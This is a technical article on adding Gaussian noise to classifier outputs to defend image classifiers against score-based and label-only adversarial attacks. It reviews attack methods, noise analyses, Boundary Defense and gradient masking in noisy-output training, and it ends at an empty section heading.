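# Gaussian noise on model outputs as a defence against adversarial attacks

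## How a classifier is attacked through its scores, and where noise can be added

Gaussian noise on model outputs is a defence for machine-learning services that answer each query with numbers. A typical service accepts an image and returns a score for every class it knows, such as "cat" or "dog". An attacker can change the image slightly, check whether the score for the right answer has dropped, and repeat until the service gets the image wrong. Before returning the scores, the defender adds to each one a small random number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. The defender hopes that ordinary users will hardly notice the noise, but that the attacker will no longer be able to tell which changes lowered the score. Researchers disagree about how well this works, and about whether adding noise to the image or inside the network would work better. Most of their tests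 concern image classifiers.

### From image to label

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and ship, and give it a photograph of a cat. The network computes one raw number per class, the logit. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and 0.0 for ship. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

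The three powers are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47, so the probabilities are 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for ship. The label is the class with the largest probability. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the largest logit gives the same label.

A service may return either kind of number or something else, and the word "score" covers all of these. In 2018, for example, Google's Cloud Vision service returned "confidence scores" for a handful of top classes, and those scores did not add up to one.

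The margin is the score of the top class minus the score of its nearest rival. For the cat photograph it is 1.0 in logits and 0.446 in probabilities. Attackers usually work with a signed version, which compares the correct class $y$ with the best of the others:

$$L(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x)$$

Here $s_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for image $x$. $L$ equals the margin while the classifier is right and turns negative when the classifier is wrong. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) uses this sign change as its criterion for a successful attack.

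Some attacks minimise a loss similar to $L$. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) first takes logarithms of the probabilities, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class and the logarithm reduces that dominance. Because the probabilities come from a softmax, the difference between two of their logarithms equals the difference between the corresponding logits. For example, the logarithm of 0.705/0.259 is 1.0, which is the margin in logits. Without noise, an attacker who receives probabilities can therefore calculate the logit margin.

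### What the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model mislabels it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) sets three conditions on the changed image: the model gives it a wrong label, its distance from the original is at most $\epsilon$, and it is still a valid image. A common limit lets each pixel value change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

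A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use back-propagation, which computes gradients, to find which way to change each pixel. In projected gradient descent, the attacker repeatedly takes small steps in that direction and adjusts the image whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. Adding noise to the returned scores does not hinder this attacker, who can run the model privately without the noise. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, suspect that output noise had received so little study because most defences came from white-box research, where it was of no use.

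Without the weights, an attacker has to send queries. In a score-based attack he sees the returned scores and uses them to improve the input query by query. In a label-only attack he sees just the predicted class. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how much the scores are worth to him. They ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

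| What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At $2.40 per thousand queries, the price quoted for one commercial image service, an attack costs less than $30 per image with the scores and roughly $6,500 without them. A service could therefore make attacks much more expensive by returning only labels, but many users need the confidence values. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives the example of medical applications, where it matters that decisions rest on high-confidence outputs.

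In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, often on the target's answers, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and sends the resulting image to the target. This avoids a long series of queries about each image, but the image does not always fool the target, particularly when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Noise on the target's scores can interfere only with the substitute's training data, because the attacker uses the substitute, not the target's scores, to alter the image.

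### Measuring a slope with two queries

Score-based attackers lack the gradient, so many of them measure it. Suppose the attacker nudges the cat photograph by a step of 0.001 in some direction, and the returned probability margin goes from 0.4459 to 0.4457. The slope in that direction is the change divided by the step, −0.2, so moving further that way should lower the margin. Repeating this for $m$ random directions $u_i$, and weighting each direction by its slope, gives an estimate of the whole gradient. In the form used by Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, the estimate and the update that follows it are

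$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\mu u_i) - L(x)}{\mu}\,u_i, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta\,\hat g(x_t)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the probing step, $\eta$ the size of the actual move, and $\Pi$ the operation that pulls the image back within the limit.

Attacks built on this rule differ mainly in how they choose directions. ZOO probes one pixel value at a time, querying the classifier with that value raised by 0.0001 and then lowered by 0.0001. The ImageNet network that Chen and colleagues attacked has 268,203 input values, so estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. They avoid this by updating small batches of randomly chosen pixel values.

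The 2018 attack of Ilyas and colleagues, called NES after the "natural evolution strategies" it uses, estimates the gradient by perturbing the whole image at once in random Gaussian directions. It queries the classifier forwards and backwards along each direction, so every term in the estimate is a difference between two returned losses. *Output Randomization* (2021), a paper on defending by randomised outputs, gives the formula. The attack then changes each pixel using only the sign of its estimated gradient.

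The Bandit attack, introduced in *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), saves queries by keeping a running estimate of the gradient and correcting it with two queries per step. This works because gradients at successive steps are very similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction), and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients too. On ImageNet, with at most 10,000 queries per image and a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, Bandit had a failure rate of 4.6%, compared with 22.2% for NES.

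The same paper describes a trade-off in the choice of $\mu$. A smaller step approximates the slope more closely but makes the estimate less reliable when the scores are imprecise or noisy. In the cat example, an error of 0.001 in the difference between the two margins becomes an error of 1 after the division by 0.001, five times the slope the attacker is trying to measure. Adding noise to the outputs is meant to exploit this magnification.

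However, an attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest, and it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images. A defender therefore has to make the estimate quite inaccurate before it stops being useful to the attacker.

### Keeping whatever lowers the margin

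Random search does without slopes. The attacker proposes a change, queries the changed image, and keeps the change if the margin has fallen:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \mu u & \text{if } L(x_t + \mu u) - L(x_t) < 0 \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a proposed change to the cat photograph moves the logits to 2.9, 2.1 and 0.0. The probabilities become 0.665, 0.299 and 0.037, and the margin drops from 0.446 to 0.366, so the attacker keeps the change. The attacker uses only the sign of the difference and doesn't divide it by a tiny step.

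Square Attack is the strongest well-known example. Under the per-pixel limit, it starts by laying vertical stripes over the image, then recolours randomly placed squares, which shrink as the attack goes on. Almost every pixel value stays at the full permitted distance from the original, so the proposed changes are large and tend to move the scores visibly. The attacker compares each new loss with the lowest loss so far. If the scores are noisy, that lowest loss may be low only by chance, and real improvements can then fail to beat it.

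Dashtbani and colleagues tested Square Attack and NES on an undefended ImageNet classifier. Square Attack succeeded on every image, using an average of 74 queries, while NES succeeded on 99.34% of images and averaged about 1,400 queries.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which goes through a set of mutually perpendicular directions, such as single pixels or wave patterns, in random order and adds or subtracts a fixed step along each. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the untargeted version picks whichever sign reduces the probability of the true class, so it compares only that score, not the margin. Andriushchenko and colleagues note as a weakness that a later step cannot undo a poor earlier one, because no two directions overlap. If a misleading score leads SimBA to accept a step,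 that step stays in the image.

SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), is less random because its proposals follow a fixed scheme. The attacker guesses whether each pixel value should go up or down, flips the guesses in blocks, keeps each flip that helps, and moves on to smaller blocks. To decide whether a flip helps, the attacker again compares two returned losses.

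Both families of attack therefore rely on the difference between two answers. Adding the same constant to every score would not affect them, but errors from independent noise accumulate. Each margin is the difference between two noisy scores, and each comparison is the difference between two noisy margins. If the noise on every score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the comparison has standard deviation $2\sigma$, provided that the same two classes lead in both answers.

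### Three places for the noise

Write the classifier as $s(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ stands for the earlier layers and $h$ for the later ones, and let $v$ be Gaussian noise of the appropriate size and shape. The defender can return

- with input noise: $s(x + v)$
- with feature noise: $h(g(x) + v)$
- with output noise: $s(x) + v$

Some defenders also randomise the network's weights. Output noise is the easiest of these methods to install because it requires only the vector of scores the service is about to send.

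Noise added to the input or the features passes through further layers, so its effect on the scores depends on the image. Fu and colleagues call the effect of changing the input "indirect and unpredictable". Adding noise to the output lets the defender set the size of the noise in the scores directly. Fu and colleagues also say that processing the scores after prediction preserves the predicted label, which is true of methods designed to do so, including their own. Plain Gaussian noise can change the label by moving the second-highest class above the highest, unless the service takes the label from the clean scores.

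Suppose the service adds noise to the logits of the original cat photograph and draws −0.1 for cat, +0.1 for dog and 0 for ship. It returns probabilities of 0.665, 0.299 and 0.037. The attacker saw the same numbers after a real improvement, so he would keep a change that had no effect.

### Noise on logits and noise on probabilities

"Output noise with standard deviation 0.1" can mean two different defences, depending on whether the noise is added to the logits or to the probabilities. Noise on the logits passes through the softmax, so the service still returns positive numbers that add up to one, and the noise multiplies the ratio between two probabilities by a random factor. Noise added directly to the probabilities shifts each one by an amount that doesn't depend on how large it is.

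Adding noise to the logits and adding it to the probabilities differ most in effect when the classifier is confident. For example, logits of 8, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.9988. Adding the noise from the last example (−0.1, +0.1 and 0) to these logits reduces the probability margin by about 0.0004, while adding it directly to the probabilities reduces the margin by 0.2. Noise on probabilities can also produce impossible values below 0 or above 1, which the defender then has to correct.

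The literature does not always distinguish logits from probabilities. Aithal and Li (2021) describe adding noise to "logits", but they add it to softmax outputs, which are probabilities. They then replace negative values with their absolute values and cap values at 1. Against score-based attacks, they also restore the original top class if the noise has displaced it.

In their later paper, *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Aithal and Li (2022) add noise to the softmax outputs only when the highest one falls below a threshold, and they take the label from the noisy values. Dashtbani and colleagues test this method under the label oRND but describe it as noise on logits. Comparing noise levels across papers therefore requires knowing which values the noise is added to, and for which queries.

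### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Most proposals draw new noise for every query, so the same image sent twice gets different scores. An attacker may try to average out the noise by repeating the query many times. A service could instead derive the noise from the image, for example by seeding its random number generator with a hash of the file. Repeating a query would then return the same noisy scores and give the attacker no new information, but the attacker could still get a new draw of noise by changing one pixel imperceptibly.

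### Counting successes, queries and mistakes

Three measures recur in the tests. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the service labels correctly, and for a noisy defence it must be measured on the labels users receive. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within a query budget, often 10,000 queries. The third measure is the number of queries the attacker used.

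An attack's success rate needs a limit on how far the image may change. Many label-only attacks start from an image that the classifier already mislabels and work back towards the original, so without a limit they always count as successful. Aithal and Li therefore report a second rate in their 2022 paper, which counts only results below a set level of distortion.

Average query counts can mislead because they usually cover only successful attacks. In one of the tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, Bandit needed 213 queries on average against an undefended classifier and 4.4 against one that multiplied its logits by a random factor. The average fell because the defence cut the success rate from 100% to 1.56%, and the few attacks that still succeeded did so almost immediately. When Ilyas and colleagues compare attacks in the Bandit paper, they address this problem by also reporting averages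 over a common set of images.

Noise can also make the returned label wrong by chance. Suppose an attacker has reduced an image's true probability margin to 0.05, with the correct class still ahead, and the service adds noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each probability before choosing the label. The top two classes, considered alone, swap places in about 36% of answers. An attack program that stops at the first wrong label will almost certainly stop within ten queries, and a careless experimenter will record a success even though the underlying classifier still labels the image correctly. A real adversarial example can also receive the correct label by chance.

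The remedy is to compare the true label with the label of the attacker's final image, obtained either from the classifier without noise or from many noisy answers. If the service returns noisy labels, the share of wrong answers over many repeats is probably the better measure, since each user sees only one answer. In the standard attack loop that Fu and colleagues describe, the attacker takes the model's answer to the original image as the label to defeat, so if noise has corrupted that answer, he tries to defeat the wrong label. Javeri and colleagues avoid this problem by defining success against the true label.

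Even when an attack's successes are counted correctly, some of them can be luck. Aithal and Li (2021) argue that a targeted attack's success rate cannot fall below 10% on a dataset with ten classes, because a random guess hits the chosen class one time in ten. Their own results include rates as low as 5%, so 10% is not a strict minimum. Still, when a paper reports a success rate of around 10% on ten classes under heavy noise, some of those successes may be chance.

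## The case for noise on the outputs

The argument for output noise is that the attacker needs to detect much smaller changes in the scores than the user does. In the cat example, the attacker's probing step changed the probability margin by only 0.0002, whereas the user only needs cat to keep its lead of 0.446 over dog. Suppose the service adds noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each probability. The error in the attacker's comparison then has a standard deviation of 0.02, a hundred times the change he is looking for. The error in the user's margin has a standard deviation of 0.014, so dog would overtake cat only after an error of more than 30 standard deviations, which is practically impossible.

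Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, set two requirements for output noise. It may change the label only with a small probability that the defender chooses, and it must stop the attacker from using the returned scores to build an adversarial example. To their knowledge, nobody had proposed randomising the output itself before.

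Two research groups produced the favourable results described here between 2019 and 2022. These results are best treated as historical, because later tests were less favourable. Javeri and colleagues argue that random output noise fails against attackers who average the answers or send more queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues argue that randomised defences often reduce accuracy.

### How noise swamps a measured slope

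In 2021 Aithal and Li calculated how much noise damages the slopes measured by NES, the attack that probes an image in random directions. They consider a targeted attack, in which the attacker tries to raise the probability $F_t$ of a chosen wrong class. For a random direction $u$ and a probing step $\beta$, he sends the image moved forwards and the image moved backwards, and computes

$$a = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{F_t(x-\beta u)}{F_t(x+\beta u)}$$

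The attacker learns only the number $a$ from the two queries. He uses its sign to decide which way to move along $u$, and its size to decide how much weight to give that direction.

Now let the service add independent noise $v_1$ and $v_2$ to the two answers, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise is small compared with $F_t$, then $\log(1+v/F_t)$ is approximately $v/F_t$, and the attacker obtains

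$$A \approx a + \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{v_1}{F_t} - \frac{v_2}{F_t}\right)$$

Here $F_t$ stands for both probabilities, which are nearly equal. Write $\Delta F$ for the difference between them. The true value $a$ is then about $\Delta F/(\beta F_t)$, and the error has variance $2\sigma^2/(\beta^2 F_t^2)$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the true value divided by the variance of the error:

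$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{\Delta F^2/(\beta^2F_t^2)}{2\sigma^2/(\beta^2F_t^2)} = \frac{\Delta F^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The factors of $\beta$ and $F_t$ cancel, so the ratio depends only on how far the score moves between the two queries, compared with the noise. To bound that movement, Aithal and Li assume that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (a Lipschitz constant). If $u$ has length 1, the two images are $2\beta$ apart, so $\Delta F$ is at most $2L\beta$, and

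$$\mathrm{SNR} \le \frac{2L^2\beta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This bound suggests that an attacker could counter the noise by taking longer steps. Doubling the step could quadruple the ratio, but would make the slope estimate cruder. Park, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the 2019 paper, tried longer steps with ZOO in *Output Randomization*. On MNIST's handwritten digits, these slightly raised the attack's success against a noisy classifier and significantly lowered it against an undefended one.

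Aithal and Li moved ordinary validation images in random directions and measured how much the scores changed. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the mean change was $5\times10^{-8}$. With noise of 0.01, the formula gives a ratio of $(5\times10^{-8})^2/(2\times0.01^2)$, or about $10^{-11}$. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm), that is −109. The error in the difference is therefore about 280,000 times larger than the difference itself. Aithal and Li report −106 dB, which is the result without the factor of two, along with −34 dB for a CIFAR-10 classifier and −66 dB for an MNIST one.

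At such ratios, the chance that $A$ has the wrong sign approaches one half under Aithal and Li's Gaussian approximation, but never exceeds it. The attacker's search therefore wanders at random, although Aithal and Li write that it turns in the opposite direction "with high probability".

The ImageNet figure also depends on some choices that are unfavourable to the attacker. Aithal and Li measured it with a probing step of 0.00001, although they give 0.001 as the step NES uses. If the score changes in proportion to the step, the usual step would change it by about $5\times10^{-6}$. The error would then be 2,800 times larger than the signal, which is still far too large for a single pair of queries to be useful. The approximation behind the formula fails here as well, because the average ImageNet score outside the top class was 0.0003, and noise of 0.01 is more than 30 times larger than that.

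### From noise to a query count

Aithal and Li next estimate how many more queries the attacker would need. After $n$ noisy steps, his useful progress has grown in proportion to $n$ and his accumulated error in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so progress overtakes error after roughly $1/\mathrm{SNR}$ steps. By their full formula, noise of 0.01 multiplies the number of queries by about 5,000 on CIFAR-10, 9 million on MNIST and 90 billion on ImageNet. An ImageNet attack that took 100,000 queries without noise would then need around $10^{16}$.

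To get this result, they replace the network with a function that falls steadily along the attacker's path. Their experiments suggest the estimate is too high. With their ImageNet figures, the formula predicts that NES needs about 900 times as many queries at a noise level of only $10^{-6}$. In the experiment, NES still succeeded on 80% of images at that noise level, and its successful attacks averaged about 65,000 queries, compared with 81,000 without noise. The longer step of 0.001 would account for most of the gap between prediction and experiment, because it makes the change in score larger than noise of $10^{-6}$.

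Aithal and Li also argue, with a separate theorem, that repeating each query would not help the attacker overcome the noise. They say the noise must be independent of the scores, because if the service multiplied both scores by the same factor, the factor would cancel in the logarithm of their ratio. They tested noise proportional to the score against AutoZOOM, a descendant of ZOO that needs fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.89% to about 85%.

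They use this result to explain why noise inside a network protects less well, arguing that the later layers turn such noise into changes that correlate with the true scores. The experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because its noise was an exact multiple of the score plus a tiny random remainder, whereas noise in a hidden layer differs for every query.

### Success rates as the noise grows

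Aithal and Li tested a wide range of attacks at noise levels from $10^{-6}$ to 0.1. The table gives the success rates (%) of targeted attacks on ImageNet. The limits are in iterations of the attack program, and one iteration can take several queries.

| Attack | Limit | No noise | $\sigma=10^{-6}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,000,000 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 12 | 2 |
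| NES, seeing only the top class's score | 1,000,000 | 93.6 | 89.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 200,000 | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GenAttack | 1,000,000 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimBA, single pixels | 60,000 | 100 | 92 | 2.16 | 0 | 0 |
| SimBA, wave patterns | 60,000 | 96.5 | 55 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 0 |

ZOO, which uses the smallest steps, fails at the lowest noise level. SimBA and GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that breeds new altered images from earlier ones, do not divide by a small step, and they withstand slightly more noise. Noise of 0.001 still stops both. Aithal and Li found almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images for noise up to 0.02.

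Attacks on CIFAR-10 withstood more noise, as the smaller gap between signal and noise would suggest. With a limit of 20,000 queries, the success rate of the single-pixel SimBA attack fell from 96% to 44% at noise of 0.0001 and to 12% at 0.01. ZOO's success rate fell from 97% to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Some of the remaining successes were of little use to an attacker. When NES succeeded on ImageNet despite noise of 0.01, it distorted the image about 45 times as much per pixel as it did without noise. Aithal and Li found that the program had counted some of these images as successes even though they had gone completely black.

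Untargeted attacks were harder to stop. Single-pixel SimBA still succeeded on 77% of ImageNet images at noise of 0.0001, although its success rate also fell to zero at 0.001. The hardest attack to stop was P-RGF, which estimates the gradient from queries and uses a substitute model to suggest directions. Against Inception-v3, noise of 0.01 cut its success rate from 98% to 36%. Against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the same noise cut it from 98% to 56%, and even noise of 0.1 left it at 50%. Aithal and Li attribute these figures to a good substitute and a generous distortion limit. The substitute exposes an important weakness in the defence, because it gives the attacker information that noise on the scores does not affect.

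Output noise can also disrupt an attacker who sees only labels, provided that the service chooses the label from the noisy scores, as Aithal and Li did in their label-only tests. An ordinary image has a wide enough margin to keep its label, but a label-only attacker works close to the boundary between two classes, where a little noise is enough to swap them. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, noise of 0.01 cut the success rate of the label-only version of NES from 90% to 21%. The rate fell from 100% to 20% for OPT, which measures the distance to the boundary in different directions, and from 100% to 0% for Sign-OPT, which uses only the sign of the change in that distance.

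Some label-only attacks do not depend on such fine distinctions. The Boundary Attack, which moves towards the original image in random steps, still succeeded on 88% of images in untargeted tests on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.01. Its success rate fell to 9% only when the noise reached 0.1. The attack used about a million queries per image, which Aithal and Li consider unrealistic.

### Khan and Park's tests of the same idea

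The group led by Khan and Park also adds Gaussian noise to the probabilities. *Output Randomization* reports three attacks on 100 ImageNet images. The paper lists variances, which the table converts to standard deviations:

| Noise | ZOO | NES | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 73% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.24 | 0% | 1% | 6% |

The 0% for ZOO is the paper's main result against attackers without the weights, but part of it may come from the attack program's stopping rule. Park and colleagues plot the loss during an attack on a noisy classifier. The loss jumps about, and the program stops early because it finds no improvement. An attacker who knew about the noise could remove that rule. Park and colleagues do test attackers who average several answers, and they argue that the logarithm in ZOO's loss biases the estimate even after averaging.

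The NES column is hard to reconcile with Aithal and Li's figures. At noise of 0.01, Aithal and Li found a success rate of 2%, while Park and colleagues found 73% and needed ten times as much noise to reach 2%. Differences in probing step, goal and stopping rule could each contribute to the gap. A defender who treated 0.01 as safe because of Aithal and Li's result would therefore be taking a risk.

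### Adding noise only when confidence is low

If some attacks survive noise of 0.01, the obvious answer is more noise, but noise of 0.1 on every answer can cost an ImageNet classifier up to 5 percentage points of accuracy. Boundary Defense, which Aithal and Li proposed in 2022, avoids most of this loss by adding heavy noise to only a few of the answers:

$$F_{\text{BD}}(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \max_k F_k(x) > \theta \\ F(x) + v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

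$F(x)$ is the vector of probabilities, $\theta$ is a confidence threshold and $v$ is Gaussian noise. The recommended settings for ImageNet are a threshold of 0.3 and noise of 0.1. For datasets with ten classes, the recommended threshold rises to 0.7.

They argue that ordinary images rarely fall below the threshold, and that the classifier often mislabels those that do. But an attacker can hardly avoid going below it. To make the classifier call the cat photograph a ship, he has to lower the score for cat and raise the score for ship, and at some point in between no class has a high score. A label-only attacker has even less choice, because far from the boundary every small change to the image returns the same label and he learns nothing. He therefore has to work near the boundary, where confidence is low.

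To justify the threshold, Aithal and Li calculate that a classifier with 1,000 classes is almost always wrong when it gives the true class a probability below 0.32. Noise on such answers would then do no harm. But they in effect assign about half of the remaining probability to a single rival class. If the true class has 0.3, that rival has 0.35, which is above the threshold, so the answer gets no noise. For the images that do get noise, no rival class has a probability that high, and the classifier may well be labelling them correctly.

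The measured accuracy is better evidence. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the recommended setting lowered accuracy by between 0.5 percentage points (ResNet-50) and 1.5 (Inception-v3), so the usual summary of "about 1%" is fair. Thresholds above 0.6 lowered it by nearly 5 points. Accuracy barely fell on MNIST and CIFAR-10, except for a small CIFAR-10 network that lost 1.5 points at high thresholds.

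Against targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, the defence worked very well. All the figures below are success rates with noise of 0.1:

| Targeted attack | No defence | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 69% | 8% |
| SimBA | 96.5% | 6% | 2% |
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign-OPT (label-only) | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump (label-only) | 100% | 34% | 0% |

Aithal and Li also raised the attackers' query budget from 10,000 to 10 billion, and no attack rose above 12%. At a thousand queries per second, 10 billion queries would take almost four months per image, so the attack programs presumably stopped long before using the full budget.

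Untargeted attacks were more successful. At the recommended threshold of 0.3, SimBA succeeded on 96% of ImageNet images and Square Attack on 38%, within a set limit on distortion. Raising the threshold to 0.4 cut SimBA's success rate to zero but left Square Attack's at 30%. A threshold of 0.6 reduced Square Attack's success rate to 15% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

The rule probably explains much of this. When two classes swap places, their scores are equal, so neither can be above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore covers every swap, but a threshold of 0.3 misses many. If cat and dog together hold 90% of the probability, they swap at 0.45. An untargeted attacker can then push the image from cat to dog while the service returns exact scores the whole way. A targeted attacker more often has to pass through a region where many classes share the probability. Aithal and Li left transfer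 attacks for later work.

### Cheap to install

Output noise is appealing partly because it is easy to implement. The service computes its scores as usual, then runs one more line of code that adds a random number to each class's score. For ImageNet that means 1,000 random numbers per query, which is negligible work compared with running the network. Boundary Defense also needs one comparison.

An operator can add noise to a model's outputs without retraining the model. In adversarial training, the main alternative, the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly, which takes a lot of compute and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Output noise also works on a model the operator has bought and cannot alter, and the operator can change the noise level at any time.

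The noise is a problem for users who need the scores. Noise of 0.01 makes little difference to a top score of 0.9, but it is far larger than most of the other 999 scores on ImageNet. Aithal and Li's correction for negative values turns each of those small scores into a positive number averaging about 0.008. They add up to roughly 8, although the whole list of probabilities should total 1. The service could rescale the list, but that would shrink the top score too.

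### Training with noisy outputs

Noise on the returned scores cannot stop a white-box attacker, so Park and colleagues propose a second defence for that case. They add Gaussian noise to the logits during training and remove it at deployment. This is supposed to make the weights harder to attack, and it leaves the attacker no randomness to average away.

To see what such training does, let $f$ be the vector of logits for one image and $\ell(f)$ the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. With noise $\varepsilon$ on the logits, training minimises the average of $\ell(f+\varepsilon)$. For small noise,

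$$\ell(f+\varepsilon) \approx \ell(f) + \varepsilon^{\top}\nabla \ell(f) + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. The noise has mean zero, so the middle term averages to zero. The noises on different logits are independent, so in the last term only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f+\varepsilon) \approx \ell(f) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k H_{kk}$$

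Training with noise therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on curvature. (Park and colleagues leave out the factor ½, which changes only the strength of the penalty.) For cross-entropy, $H_{kk}$ equals $p_k(1-p_k)$, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the bracketed term is 0.435. For the confident prediction, with logits of 8, 1 and 0, it is 0.0025. The network can thus reduce the penalty by pushing its logits apart. Park and colleagues see this as a benefit because it gives the true class a larger margin.

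But a larger logit margin does not by itself make a classifier robust. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, every margin grows a hundredfold but every image keeps its label, so an attacker has to change an image no more than before. Training could also move the class boundaries away from the images, but the penalty does not require this.

Park and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 100, which is far too large for the small-noise formula to be exact, but the tendency the formula describes still appeared. As training converged, the logit of the predicted class grew to roughly 100 times the size of the others, and it grew in proportion to the noise level.

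### Robustness or hidden gradients?

They then attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with projected gradient descent, using two different losses. One was cross-entropy. The other was the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the true class with its strongest rival, usually in logits. The table shows the accuracy of a large network called Wide ResNet:

| Training | No attack | Cross-entropy attack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
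|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.30% | 47.95% | 48.61% |
| Noisy outputs | 94.38% | 88.07% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial and noisy outputs | 88.92% | 82.03% | 42.09% |

Training with noisy outputs lowers accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point, but the model's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack is 0.0%. Adversarial examples within the permitted limit therefore existed for practically every test image. The cross-entropy attack failed to find most of them, so accuracy under that attack is misleadingly high, at nearly double that of adversarial training.

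This happens because the logits are large. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the true class. If the true class leads by 100, its rival has a probability of about $10^{-44}$, and with a slightly larger lead 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero. Every component of the gradient is then zero, and the attacker has no direction to follow. The difference between two logits avoids this problem because its gradient with respect to those logits is 1 and −1, however far apart they are.

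*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) shows the same effect on a different CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost every component of the classifier's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and projected gradient descent was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, made the attack work again. According to the paper, extreme scaling could also hide the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss, so switching losses is not guaranteed to help.

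A large gap between an attack's success rates with the cross-entropy and margin losses is a recognised warning sign. In one case in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss. This happened because the cross-entropy gradient varied in size by several orders of magnitude and the attack program did not normalise it. Another check is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change the image. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a classifier that kept 16% accuracy under one such attack with cross-entropy, which suggests that the attack failed.

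Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe this pattern in general terms in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence appears to defeat attacks that follow gradients, but attackers can get around it. Park and colleagues similarly attribute their own result to the cross-entropy attack getting stuck in a local maximum of the loss.

Their transfer experiment supports the view that the noise works by hiding gradients. They assumed an attacker who had the same training data and network design and used them to train a substitute model. His attacks were very successful when he trained the substitute without noise, but far less successful when he trained it with noise, presumably because the noise hid the substitute's gradients from him.

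Park and colleagues therefore recommend combining noisy outputs with adversarial training, which they say offsets the weakness against the Carlini-Wagner attack. But the combination was 2.6 points more accurate than adversarial training alone on ordinary images and 6.5 points less accurate under that attack. A smaller network showed the same pattern, and adding noise lowered its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 44.27% to 39.62%.

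## The case for noise on the input or inside the network

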